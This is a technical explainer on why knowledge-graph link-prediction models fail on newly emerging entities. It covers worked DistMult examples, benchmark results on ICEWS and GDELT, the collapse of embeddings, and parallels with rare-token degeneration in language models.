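# How learned graph models fail on entities absent from their training data

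## Entities, embeddings and what counts as new

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about entities, such as people, places and organisations. Each fact links two entities by a named relation, as in (Germany, negotiates with, Canada). Some of these graphs are very large. DBpedia, which software builds from the summary boxes of Wikipedia articles, has 4.6 million entities, according to *Open-World Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shi and Weninger, 2017). They are also missing many facts. In Freebase, another public graph, 75% of the people have no recorded nationality, according to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025).

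Link prediction infers missing or future facts from the facts already in a graph. Most models for it learn a vector for each entity during training, so they have trouble with entities added later. Live graphs gain new entities all the time. Shi and Weninger counted 36,340 new English-language entities in DBpedia over six months, or about 200 a day. A graph small enough to work through by hand shows what goes wrong.

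### A graph with six entities

The example imitates ICEWS, a database of political events from news reports that supplies several standard benchmarks. The facts themselves are invented:

- (France, negotiates with, Germany, 3 March)
- (Germany, negotiates with, Canada, 5 March)
- (Prime Minister of Romania, makes a statement to, Government of Romania, 6 March)
- (Prime Minister of Romania, visits, France, 9 March)
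- (Government of Mexico, negotiates with, Canada, 11 March)

This is a temporal knowledge graph, rather than a static one, because its facts have dates. A typical question is (France, negotiates with, ?, 20 March). Suppose the right answer is Canada and the training data do not contain that fact. The model has to rank all six entities in its candidate catalogue, and Canada should be near the top.

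Most models do this with what Daza, Cochez and Groth (2020), in *Inductive Entity Representations from Text via Link Prediction*, call a lookup table. The table has one row for each entity, and the row holds that entity's embedding, the vector that stands for it in every calculation. Relations have vectors too. A scoring function then turns the vectors of a possible fact into a single number. One of the simplest is DistMult, from *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014), which multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the results:

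s(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

Here h is the embedding of the first entity, r that of the relation and t that of the second entity. DistMult ignores dates, so the example drops them for now. (Temporal models add machinery for time, but many of them still start from the same kind of table.)

Real embeddings have hundreds of positions. With only two, let France be (1, 2), "negotiates with" be (2, −0.5) and Canada be (1.5, 1). The score for Canada is then 1 × 2 × 1.5 + 2 × (−0.5) × 1 = 3 − 1 = 2. The same sum for every candidate gives this:

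| Candidate | Embedding | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.63 |
| Canada | (1.5, 1) | 2 | 0.23 |
| Government of Mexico | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| France | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Government of Romania | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.01 |
| Prime Minister of Romania | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the values add up to 1. For Canada that is e² ÷ (e³ + e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 7.39 ÷ 31.70.

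Training starts from random numbers in every row. For each training fact, the program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. For (France, negotiates with, Germany), the loss with the numbers above is −ln 0.63, about 0.46. Gradient descent adjusts all the vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises Germany's score and lowers the scores of the other candidates. Chen, Minervini and colleagues (2021), in *Relation Prediction as an Auxiliary Training Objective for Improving Multi-Relational Graph Representations*, use a version that scores every entity in the catalogue for every question. Negative sampling needs less computation because it compares the true fact with only a batch of corrupted ones, made by swapping one entity for another.

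Researchers measure accuracy by the rank of the right answer. Canada is second in the table, but the usual protocol first removes any other true answer. France did negotiate with Germany, so the protocol removes Germany and Canada moves up to first. Its reciprocal rank, 1 divided by the rank, is 1. The same fact also yields the reverse question, (?, negotiates with, Canada), whose right answer is France. For that question, the protocol removes Germany and the Government of Mexico. Canada itself is still in the catalogue and scores 4 against 2 for France, so France is second and its reciprocal rank is ½. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over the two questions is 0.75.

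DistMult's obvious flaw is that swapping the two entities doesn't change the score. This is harmless for negotiations, but a prime minister's statement to a government is a different event from the government's statement to the prime minister. DistMult is still a serious baseline. Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017), in *Knowledge Base Completion*, found that a carefully tuned DistMult could rank the right answer in the top ten more often than 27 of 29 published models. Other scoring functions use different arithmetic but still rely on a table of entity vectors. TransE, for instance, adds the relation's vector to the first entity's and measures how close the sum is to the second's.

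### Adding a seventh entity

*Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a presidential candidate in Mexico first appears in the news on 1 April. The question is to whom the candidate will make a statement, and the correct answer is the Government of Mexico.

How a lookup-table model handles this question depends on which entities the programmer included in the table. If the table covers only the entities in the training data, the candidate has no row and the model cannot compute a score. If it covers every entity in the dataset, including those that first appear in the test period, the candidate's row holds random starting values. Suppose these values are (0.3, −0.4) and the vector for "makes a statement to" is (1, 2). Of the six older entities, Germany then scores highest (−0.2), the Government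 of Mexico comes fourth (−0.5) and France comes last (−1.3). Had the random number generator produced (−0.3, 0.4) instead, all six scores would change sign, with France first and Germany last. Both rankings result from random values that have nothing to do with Mexico or elections.

Shi and Weninger write that a fact about an entity absent from the training data "will only ever be represented by its initial random vector". This is strictly true only if training never updates the entity's vector. When every entity is scored as a possible answer to every training question, training does update the vector, because the entity is treated as a wrong answer each time. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that in language models, the vectors of never-used symbols drift together until they are nearly the same. Whether or not training updates the vector, it contains no information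 about the entity.

So far the candidate has been a new query entity, the one the question is about. The candidate could also be a new answer entity, for example if the question is whom the Government of Mexico will criticise on 1 April. If the candidate has no row in the embedding table, the model cannot select it as the answer, however well it represents the Mexican government. If the row is random, the model can score the candidate, but only by comparing the government's vector, which may be sensible, with random values.

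A graph neural network computes an entity's vector from its neighbours, but this does not help an entity that has none. In each layer of this process, called message passing, the network takes the vectors of all the entities that share facts with a given entity, transforms each one according to the relation, adds them up and passes the sum through a further function to get the entity's new vector. After one layer, Canada's vector depends on Germany and the Government of Mexico; after two, it also depends on France, through Germany. The candidate has no neighbours on 1 April, so the sum is empty. Some networks also feed in each entity's own previous vector, but the candidate's is the random row. For entities that arrive without links, *Improving Inductive Link Prediction Using Hyper-Relational Facts* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2021) replaces message passing with a plain linear layer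 over features from each entity's name and description.

That replacement is an inductive model, which can handle entities outside its training data because it computes their vectors by a general rule. A transductive model can handle only the entities it was trained on. Daza and colleagues found, however, that when all the test entities were in the training data, transductive models did significantly better than encoders that read descriptions. They explain that an encoder has to learn a complicated function from words to vectors, whereas a lookup table can store a good vector for each entity.

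The term "closed-world assumption" has two meanings that are easily confused. Shi and Weninger, and Zhao and colleagues, use it to mean that the set of entities is fixed, while in logic and databases it means that any fact missing from the record is false. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a graph with no link between the actor Leonard Nimoy and *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption he was not in the film, and under the open-world assumption the graph leaves the matter undecided. The two senses are independent. For example, *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) treats missing facts as unknown but keeps the set of entities fixed.

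### Four situations that go by the name "unseen"

A model can have plenty of information about an entity that was absent from its training data. How much it has depends on which facts about the entity are available when the model is queried, and on whether the missing link leads to a known entity or to another new one. Papers differ on both conditions and often use the same word for the different settings.

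The mildest case is an entity with a few facts at test time. Suppose training ended in March and the question about the candidate comes on 8 April, when the graph already contains the statement of 1 April. The candidate then has a neighbour, the Government of Mexico, that message passing can use. Ali and colleagues call this the k-shot scenario, where k is the number of such facts, and Zhao and colleagues call it the "Unknown" setting.

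The problem is different when the whole graph is new. Suppose someone loads a graph of Kenyan politics, with many facts about who met whom in Nairobi but no link to the original six entities. Every entity is new but the relations are familiar, so patterns such as "officials who visit a government tend to negotiate with it" can still apply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disconnected Emerging Knowledge Graph Oriented Inductive Link Prediction* that these patterns help only with links inside the new graph. Earlier models for this case predict a link by following a chain of facts from one entity to the other. No chain connects the Kenyan government to France, so those models cannot predict a link between them.

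In another setting, which Ali and colleagues call semi-inductive, a new entity has to be joined to known ones. They assume that in most such cases no facts about the new entity are available, only a feature vector, which they compute from its name and description. Their models rank only entities from the training graph, so the new entity can appear in the question but never as the answer. Daza and colleagues choose the candidate answers differently. Their "dynamic" evaluation includes both old and new entities, which makes the task harder because there are more wrong answers than in training. Their "transfer" evaluation includes only new ones.

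The last case is the emerging entity. Zhao and colleagues define an entity's first appearance as the earliest date on which it takes part in any fact, and ask about it on that date, so the graph contains no earlier facts about it. The new entity may be in the question or be the answer. The model still has the relation in the question, the date and everything in the graph about other entities. It can also use the new entity's name if it includes a text encoder, a pretrained language model that turns names or descriptions into vectors. Without the name, it has very little information about the new entity. If a Kenyan candidate and a Mexican candidate both first appear on 1 April, and the model is asked to whom each will make a statement, the two questions differ only in an arbitrary label. A model without random rows would have to give the same ranking for both.

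The labels in the literature are not a reliable guide to which case a paper studies. Ali and colleagues compared eight earlier set-ups and found three called "inductive" that each gave the model a different kind of information. They use "fully inductive" for a new graph with familiar relations, but the later papers *THOR* (2026) and *QORH* (2026) use it when the relations are new as well. *QORH* uses "entity-inductive" for the setting that *THOR* calls "semi-inductive", which is not the setting Ali and colleagues call "semi-inductive". It is safer to check which facts the model receives at test time.

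### New symbols and distribution shift

The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to keep performing well when the distributions differ. *Contextures* (2025) separates two kinds of change in the inputs. In the first, the test data contain only cases that were possible in training, but in different proportions, as when Germany negotiates every day instead of every week. In the second, the test data include cases that training could never have produced. A new entity belongs to the second kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that even perfect behaviour on the inputs covered by training need not constrain what a model does on other inputs.

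Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. Suppose a model that predicts electricity demand from temperature was trained on days of up to 40 degrees and is then given a day of 41. The value is new, but it lies on a scale the model already uses, next to values it was trained on. A new entity, by contrast, is a new symbol, and because the numbering of entities is arbitrary, entity 7 is not next to entity 6 in any useful sense.

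*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies test cases in which only the symbols are new. A model trains on strings such as AA and BB, labelled +1, and AB and BA, labelled −1, and is then tested on CC and CD. The label depends on whether the two letters match, so the same rule gives the answer even though C and D never occurred in training. The paper treats separately the tasks where the answer itself is a symbol absent from training, which correspond to predicting a new entity in a graph. For a softmax model every entity is a class, so a new answer entity is a class that did not exist in training, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls semantic shift.

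In the string task, a letter's identity is irrelevant and a model does best to ignore it, but in a knowledge graph an entity's identity often matters. For example, the Government of Mexico is the right answer about the presidential candidate partly because the candidate is Mexican, and on 1 April the graph does not contain that fact.

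## How much accuracy falls on entities with no history

Zhao and colleagues tested 16 earlier models and their own, TransFIR, on several thousand entities absent from the training data, including the presidential candidate in Mexico. None of the models did well. On the smallest of the four datasets, the best earlier model had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.1354 and TransFIR had 0.1687, where 1 would be perfect.

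### The datasets and the test

Three of the datasets are extracts from ICEWS, whose main purpose is to give early warning of crises. The fourth is from GDELT, a similar database that draws on broadcast, print and web news from every country, according to *Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion with Time-sensitive Relations in Hypercomplex Space* (2024). Zhao and colleagues give these sizes:

| Dataset | Period | Entities | Facts | Time steps |
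|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 2014 | 7,128 | 90,730 | 365 |
| ICEWS18 | 2018 | 23,033 | 468,558 | 304 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 2005–2015 | 10,488 | 461,329 | 4,017 |
| GDELT | 31 days | 7,691 | 2,278,405 | 2,976 |

A time step is one day in ICEWS but 15 minutes in GDELT (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024, *History Repeats Itself*), so GDELT's 2,976 steps cover 31 days. GDELT is also far denser, with about 73,000 facts a day compared with 249 in ICEWS14.

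Zhao and colleagues split each dataset by date, using the first 50% of the time steps for training, the next 20% for validation (choosing settings) and the last 30% for testing. The usual split is 80/10/10, but a longer test period includes more new entities. Entities that first appear during validation are also absent from the training data, but they don't count as emerging in the test because they already have facts on record when testing starts.

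The company Takata shows how the rule about first appearances works. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trace it through ICEWS14 in *From Shared Patterns to Individual Evidence*. Takata first appears on day 310, when a Japanese newspaper makes a statement to it. The model must predict to whom the newspaper will make a statement and, in reverse, who will make a statement to Takata. Both questions count as emerging. By day 332, when Japan makes a statement to Takata, the graph already has six facts about the company, so the question about that statement no longer counts as emerging.

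### Scores at first appearance

These are the MRRs on emerging questions for seven of the 17 models:

| Model | Method | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | ICEWS05-15 | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyGNet | Copies answers from past facts or picks from the full catalogue | 0.0111 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0067 |
| RE-GCN | Graph network run over a sequence of snapshots | 0.1175 | 0.0947 | 0.0887 | 0.0222 |
| LogCL | Graph network that combines recent and long-term history | 0.1354 | 0.0903 | 0.1917 | 0.0473 |
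| TLogic | Rules mined from paths through past facts | 0.0122 | 0.0141 | 0.0121 | 0.0733 |
| CompGCN | Graph network for static graphs | 0.0682 | 0.0638 | 0.1885 | 0.0472 |
| InGram | Builds vectors for new entities from their links | 0.0563 | 0.0254 | 0.0771 | 0.0471 |
| TransFIR | Borrows patterns from known entities with similar names | 0.1687 | 0.1177 | 0.2204 | 0.1103 |

LogCL's 0.1354 is an average of reciprocal ranks, which weight the top few places so heavily that the average mostly reflects how often the model ranks the right answer at or near first. It doesn't mean that the right answer typically ranked seventh or eighth, even though 1 ÷ 0.1354 is about 7.4. LogCL put the right answer in its top three for 18% of the ICEWS14 questions and in its top ten for 23%. For the other 77%, the right answer ranked eleventh or lower among 7,128 candidates. TransFIR put the right answer in its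 top ten for 32% of the questions.

These scores are still far above chance. A random ordering of 7,128 entities would have an MRR of about 0.0013, and LogCL's is roughly a hundred times higher. One source of this accuracy is the relation in the question, as two simple baselines from Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues show. The strict baseline gives a possible fact a positive score only if the same fact has occurred before, so every candidate answer to a question about a new entity gets zero. The relaxed baseline ignores who the question is about and scores each candidate by how often it has been the answer for any entity with the same relation. In their example, the graph lists the footballer Marta's clubs over nine years, and the question is where Aitana Bonmatí, who isn't in the graph, will play. The Swedish club Umeå IK scores 4/9, or 0.44, because Marta played there in four of the nine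 years. This guess is crude but better than a random one. The relaxed baseline doesn't help when the new entity is itself the answer, because a new entity has never been an answer before.

*Learning from History* (2020) introduced CyGNet, which relies heavily on repetition. Because many facts recur, the model picks out likely repeats from a list of past answers, so it makes sense that it does so badly here. InGram was built for new entities, so it is more surprising that it scores below LogCL on all four datasets. Zhao and colleagues point out that inductive methods of this sort assume a new entity arrives with some links. In their "Unknown" setting, where a new entity already has a few facts, every model they compared did better.

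Zhang, Gao and colleagues reran TransFIR from its released code. They got 0.1618, 0.1152 and 0.2123 on the three ICEWS datasets, all within 5% of the original scores. On GDELT they got 0.0860, compared with the original 0.1103.

### Overall accuracy and emerging accuracy

*Learning Neural Ordinary Equations for Forecasting Future Links on Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives an early comparison of accuracy on new entities with accuracy overall. Its model, TANGO, had an MRR of 0.4286 on all ICEWS05-15 test questions but only 0.0581 on those that involved an entity absent from the training data. The strongest competing model, RE-Net, fell from 0.4023 to 0.0502. The test wasn't limited to each entity's first appearance, so some of these entities may already have had a few facts.

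The gap is smaller for INSPIRE, the model that Zhang, Gao and colleagues propose, which supplements shared patterns with whatever facts about an entity have accumulated:

| Dataset | MRR, all test questions | MRR, emerging questions |
|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.4305 | 0.2264 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.3123 | 0.1877 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 0.5253 | 0.2587 |
| GDELT | 0.1084 | 0.1623 |

On the ICEWS datasets, accuracy on emerging entities is between 49% and 60% of overall accuracy. Part of that gap comes from repetition, since many questions about known entities are easy because their answers have occurred before. *TKGB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates out the ICEWS14 questions whose answer had already occurred with the same entity and relation, and for which history offered at most ten such answers. TLogic put the right answer in its top ten for 98.1% of these questions and 46.0% of the rest. Questions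 about an entity with no history can't be in the first group, so the 46.0% is the fairer comparison. But TLogic's figure on emerging questions in ICEWS14 is 2.6%. The two papers split the data differently, and the 46.0% still includes some repeated facts, but a drop that large suggests that losing easy repeats explains only part of the gap.

GDELT is the exception, with higher accuracy on emerging questions than overall, because its overall accuracy is unusually low. INSPIRE's overall score on GDELT is about a third of its overall score on ICEWS18 and a fifth of that on ICEWS05-15, while its score on GDELT newcomers is only a little below its scores on ICEWS newcomers.

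One likely reason is that Zhang, Gao and colleagues use raw ranks, which leave other true answers in the list. Zhao and colleagues remove them, which may be why TransFIR's GDELT score fell in the rerun. The average GDELT time step has 828 facts. If the United States makes statements to ten governments within the same 15 minutes, a perfect model would put those ten in the first ten places, but its score would still average only 0.29 over the ten questions. This probably lowers scores for busy, established actors far more often than for newcomers, which have about 1.6 facts each in their first time step.

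Raw ranks can't be the whole explanation, though. INSPIRE scores 0.1072 on questions about a GDELT newcomer, almost the same as its overall score, and 0.2176 when the newcomer is the answer, so the reversal comes from questions about established entities. GDELT's labels may help the model. Zhao and colleagues quote one that begins "EGYPT (EGY@ OPP REF LEG SPY", which looks more like a set of roles within a country than a person or an organisation. Such a "new" entity could be a new combination of familiar parts, and the word "Egypt" helps predict who will deal with it. But Zhao and colleagues also found that TransFIR sometimes did better on GDELT without the text. And TLogic, which uses past facts rather than names, is the best of the earlier models on GDELT newcomers, though it came near the bottom on the ICEWS datasets.

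The choice of model version may also matter. Zhang, Gao and colleagues kept the version of INSPIRE that did best on questions about emerging entities in the validation period, so the overall score comes from a model selected for how well it handles those entities. They used a single random seed, but nearby settings scored 0.1650 to 0.1971 on these questions in GDELT, so the high figure is probably not a fluke. None of these explanations has been tested directly. But the GDELT result does mean that a question about an emerging entity isn't always harder than the average question, since the comparison also depends on how hard the other questions are.

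### How common newcomers are

Newcomers make up a large share of the entities in the test period but only a small share of the questions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report both:

| Dataset | Newcomers, as a share of entities active in the test period | Emerging questions, as a share of all test questions |
|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 24.46% | 4.54% |
| ICEWS18 | 20.52% | 2.72% |
| ICEWS05-15 | 25.20% | 1.49% |
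| GDELT | 13.33% | 0.166% |

The two columns differ so much because an entity produces emerging questions only in its first time step, while established entities produce ordinary questions throughout the test period. In GDELT, 785 of the roughly 5,900 active entities are new. With 1,554,472 test questions, the average active entity is the right answer about 264 times. The average new entity is the right answer 2.6 times in the whole test period, including 1.6 times in its first time step.

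The shares also depend on the denominator. Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that emerging entities are "roughly 25% of all entities", but by the counts in their appendix, they make up between 13% and 19% of the entities in each dataset. The 25% is closer to their share of the entities active in the test period, at least for ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15.

The share of test entities absent from training varies even more across the eight larger datasets in *TGB 2.0* (Gastinger, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which use the first 70% of the facts for training and the last 15% for testing. It ranges from 1%, for installations and updates in an Android app market, to 34%, for facts from Wikidata. For the full ICEWS record from 1995 to 2022 it is 5%, well below the figures for the shorter extracts. A longer training period gives more actors time to appear, and the test period is a smaller part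 of the whole.

Performance on emerging entities barely affects an average over all questions. On ICEWS14, questions about emerging entities are 4.54% of the total and INSPIRE's MRR on them is 0.2264, so they contribute about 0.010 to its overall MRR of 0.4305. If the model scored zero on all of them, its overall MRR would still be 0.420. On GDELT, the same failure would lower the overall MRR from 0.1084 to 0.1081. A researcher who saw only the overall score could easily mistake a complete failure on emerging entities for the effect of slightly worse settings.

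Zhang, Gao and colleagues therefore also report an average that gives each answer entity the same weight, however many questions it appears in. They compute it over all questions whose answer first appeared during the test period, including questions from after that first appearance. On ICEWS14, INSPIRE scores 0.1913 on these questions when every question counts equally and 0.1228 when every entity does. Even among new entities, the usual average overstates how well the model does on the average entity, because the model ranks the most frequent ones best.

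## The view that training itself makes new entities indistinguishable

If an embedding table has rows for entities that first appear in the test period, those rows start out as different from one another as any other rows. One explanation for the low scores is that training then makes them almost identical, so the model can no longer distinguish the presidential candidate in Mexico from Takata.

Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They compared LogCL's entity embeddings on ICEWS14 just after random initialisation and after training. At initialisation, the embeddings of entities absent from the training data were 1.0201 times as spread out as those of known entities. After training, they were 0.0055 times as spread out. In a two-dimensional plot, the new entities had also moved away from the known ones, and plots for the other three datasets look similar.

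### How the Collapse Ratio works

Both figures are Collapse Ratios. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix, a square table that holds the variance of each embedding position and the covariance of each pair of positions. Its determinant is a single number that is large only if the points spread out in every direction. With two positions, it is the product of the two variances minus the square of the covariance. Zhao and colleagues define the spread of a set of embeddings with d positions as

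spread = (determinant of the covariance matrix)^(1/(2d))

which is roughly the average width of the cloud of points per direction. The Collapse Ratio is the spread of the emerging entities divided by the spread of the known ones.

Here is a small example with d = 2, so the exponent is ¼:

| Group | Embeddings | Determinant | Spread | Collapse Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known entities | (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) | 16 | 2 | |
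| New entities in a clump | (3.1, 1.1), (3.1, 0.9), (2.9, 1.1), (2.9, 0.9) | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| New entities close to a line | (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.02, −0.02), (−0.02, 0.02) | 0.0016 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the clump, each position has a variance of 0.01 and the covariance is zero, so the determinant is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. In the last row, both variances are 2.0002 and the covariance is 1.9998, so the determinant is only 2.0002² − 1.9998², or 0.0016. Yet two of the entities in that row are still as far apart as opposite corners of the known group. A low ratio can therefore mean that the entities have merged or only that they no longer vary in some directions.

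LogCL's published settings use 200 positions, so a few flat directions are unlikely to produce a very low ratio. If a single direction shrank a thousandfold, the ratio would fall by only about 3%. If half of the directions kept their full width, the other half would have to shrink about 33,000-fold to produce a ratio of 0.0055. LogCL therefore lost spread either across a very large share of its directions or by an extreme amount in fewer of them.

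The ratio also doesn't show where each group is, because it compares only their spreads around their own centres. It can fall because the known entities spread out, even if the spread of the new ones doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues report the ratio but not the two spreads. The ratio fell by a factor of about 185 between the two measurements, but if the spread of the known entities had grown tenfold, that of the new ones would have shrunk by a factor of only about 18.5.

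Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of supervision, since no training fact involves the new entities. That can't fully explain it, because rows that training never changed would keep their random starting values and therefore their spread. Training must either change the new entities' rows or push the known entities' rows very far apart.

### The gradient on an entity that is never the answer

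The cross-entropy loss does act on them. Let q be the query vector, which the model computes from the known parts of the question, and let v_e be the output vector of entity e. The score of e is s_e = q · v_e, the sum of the position-by-position products. If the recorded answer is entity a, the loss is

L = −s_a + ln(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

with one term in the bracket for each entity in the catalogue. The derivative of L with respect to s_e is p_e − y_e, where p_e is the probability that the model gives to e, and y_e is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for every other entity. Since s_e is q · v_e, the gradient on the entity's vector is

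(p_e − y_e) q

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate, from each entity's vector. For the recorded answer, p_e − 1 is negative, so its vector moves towards q. Every other entity's vector moves away from q by an amount proportional to that entity's probability. A known entity that is sometimes the answer therefore gets both kinds of update, while an entity that is in the catalogue but never the answer is only pushed away.

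In the six-entity example, this narrows the gap between the scores of two such entities. For the question (France, negotiates with, ?), DistMult's query vector is (2, −1), which is France's embedding multiplied by that of "negotiates with". Suppose the catalogue also contains the Mexican candidate and Takata, with random rows (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4). Their scores are 1 and −1, and their probabilities are 0.078 and 0.011. With a learning rate of 1, much larger than a real one, a single update moves the candidate to (0.14, −0.32) and Takata to (−0.32, 0.41). Their scores become 0.61 and −1.05, which reduces the gap from 2 to 1.66.

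If both rows had moved by the same amount, the gap would still be 2. Shifting every row in a group equally leaves the group's spread and Collapse Ratio unchanged. The gap narrowed because the candidate had the higher score and moved about seven times as far.

This holds for any two entities a and b that are never the answer. With learning rate η, a small update changes the squared distance between their vectors by about

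−2η (s_a − s_b)(p_a − p_b)

The entity with the higher score also has the higher probability, so the two brackets always have the same sign and the distance cannot grow. This holds for every training question, however the known entities move during training. It need not hold for known entities, because training pulls each of them towards the questions it answers.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks by much. Suppose a new entity has a probability of 1/7,128 (an even share of the ICEWS14 catalogue), q has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. One question then narrows a small gap along q by about one part in seven million. The training half of ICEWS14 has roughly 45,000 facts, or 90,000 questions if each fact is asked in both directions. After a hundred passes, with the questions spread evenly over 200 directions of q, the gap in each direction would be less than 1%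 narrower. These values are only illustrative, but under them plain gradient descent would shrink the distance by far less than a factor of 185.

Weight decay, a common technique that multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below 1 at each update, could shrink the rows much faster. Known entities regain length from the facts they take part in, but new entities have no such facts. If each update multiplies a row by 0.999, then after 5,000 updates the row keeps 0.999^5,000, or about 0.007, of its starting length, and the distance between any two such rows shrinks by the same factor. This is close to the measured 0.0055, but 0.999 is a strong decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the factor per update would be 0.99999, and 5,000 updates would remove only 5% of the length.

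### Which causes apply to LogCL

*Local-Global History-aware Contrastive Learning for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LogCL, confirms the main conditions for the push. LogCL starts from random entity vectors and trains with a softmax over all entities, so entities without training facts are wrong answers to every training question. It makes one update per time step, so 5,000 updates would take about 27 passes over the roughly 182 training days that Zhao and colleagues used for ICEWS14.

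The case for weight decay is weaker. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001, a dropout rate of 0.2 and the Adam optimiser, but no weight decay. The code could still apply some, so the role of weight decay in LogCL is uncertain.

The simple derivation leaves out another possible cause in LogCL, which doesn't score the rows of its table directly. Each row first goes through two graph layers and a recurrent unit, which updates the vector from one day to the next. For an entity with no facts, the graph layers apply only the "self-loop", which multiplies the entity's vector by a matrix that all entities share. Training adjusts this matrix to suit the known entities. If the matrix comes to shrink directions that don't help with the training questions, it will bring the new entities' vectors closer together even if their rows never change. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether they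 measured the rows or the outputs of these layers.

Other parts of the model could also affect the ratio. LogCL has a second loss that pushes the representations of different questions apart. This may widen the spread of known entities only, because an entity with no facts is never the subject of a training question. On the ICEWS datasets, Chen and colleagues also add static background information about entities, which might give some new entities an extra source of updates.

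Zhao and colleagues provide a little evidence that the amount of training matters. They retrained several models on different splits of ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15. Accuracy on emerging entities generally fell as the training period got shorter, but some of the older models improved slightly on the shortest period, which covered the first 20% of the timeline. They think these models were undertrained and had therefore collapsed less, but this is a guess because they don't give Collapse Ratios for those runs.

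The paper's own model, TransFIR, has a Collapse Ratio of 0.8677 on ICEWS14. Its entity vectors come from a text encoder and stay frozen during training. This result fits the view that updating the vectors causes the collapse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the updates, because TransFIR also uses the entities' names and has a quite different architecture. A cleaner test would freeze the vectors of new entities in LogCL and train everything else as usual.

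### Freezing rare words in language models

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, did something close to this with a language model. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, much as LogCL predicts an entity. They compute a vector from the preceding text, multiply it by the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary and apply a softmax. The gradient on a token's output embedding therefore has the same form, (p_e − y_e) q.

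In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) observed that most word embeddings end up in a narrow cone, pointing in similar directions, especially with large training datasets. They called this the representation degeneration problem. Their models used weight tying, in which the model uses the same vector to read a word and to predict it. They proposed a training penalty called cosine regularisation, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the cone can still form under certain conditions.

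Yu and colleagues looked at how the cone forms. They trained a six-layer model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided its vocabulary into frequent tokens (30%), medium ones (50%) and rare ones (20%). The rare embeddings broke away from the rest first, and the other groups followed. They then trained the model again with the rare embeddings frozen at their random starting values:

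| | Normal training | Rare embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropy, all tokens | 0.293 | 0.739 |
| Isotropy, rare tokens | 0.198 | 0.831 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 20.77 | 20.78 |
| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 16.58 | 16.48 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 813.76 | 3,017.53 |

Isotropy is a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly the embeddings are spread over all directions. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Freezing the embeddings of a fifth of the vocabulary prevented most of the degeneration in the whole table. Other runs froze the rare embeddings only for a while, and isotropy dropped steeply whenever training on them began. This is good causal evidence that updates to rare tokens produce the cone.

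Freezing also raised perplexity on rare tokens almost fourfold, because it blocked useful updates along with harmful ones. Yu and colleagues therefore split the gradient on a rare token into three parts. The first pulls the token towards contexts where it is the right answer. The second pushes it away from contexts where the right answer is a common token, and the third pushes it away from contexts where the right answer is a different rare token. They always kept the pull and switched off the pushes in various combinations. The push from common-token contexts caused most of the harm. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with that push on as with it off.

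Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, reduces this push according to how rarely a token has appeared recently. In their main experiment, it cut perplexity on rare tokens from 438.67 to 75.39 and raised isotropy from 0.377 to 0.813, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

Gating would help an emerging entity much less than a rare token. A rare token appears in a few contexts, and gating protects what the model learns from them. An emerging entity has no training facts, so gating has nothing to protect. Because the entity's count is zero, the gate would close completely and leave its embedding row at its random starting values.

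### The part played by the optimiser

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* attributes the problem to the push. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) argue that this explanation is incomplete and that much of the problem comes from Adam, the optimiser used for most language models and for LogCL.

Their argument starts from the same gradient. For any one prediction, the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the terms p_e − y_e add up to zero over the vocabulary. The pushes on all the wrong tokens together balance the pull on the right one, so plain gradient descent moves individual embeddings but never their average. The push alone, which the literature calls the "common enemy effect", therefore can't explain a drift of the whole table.

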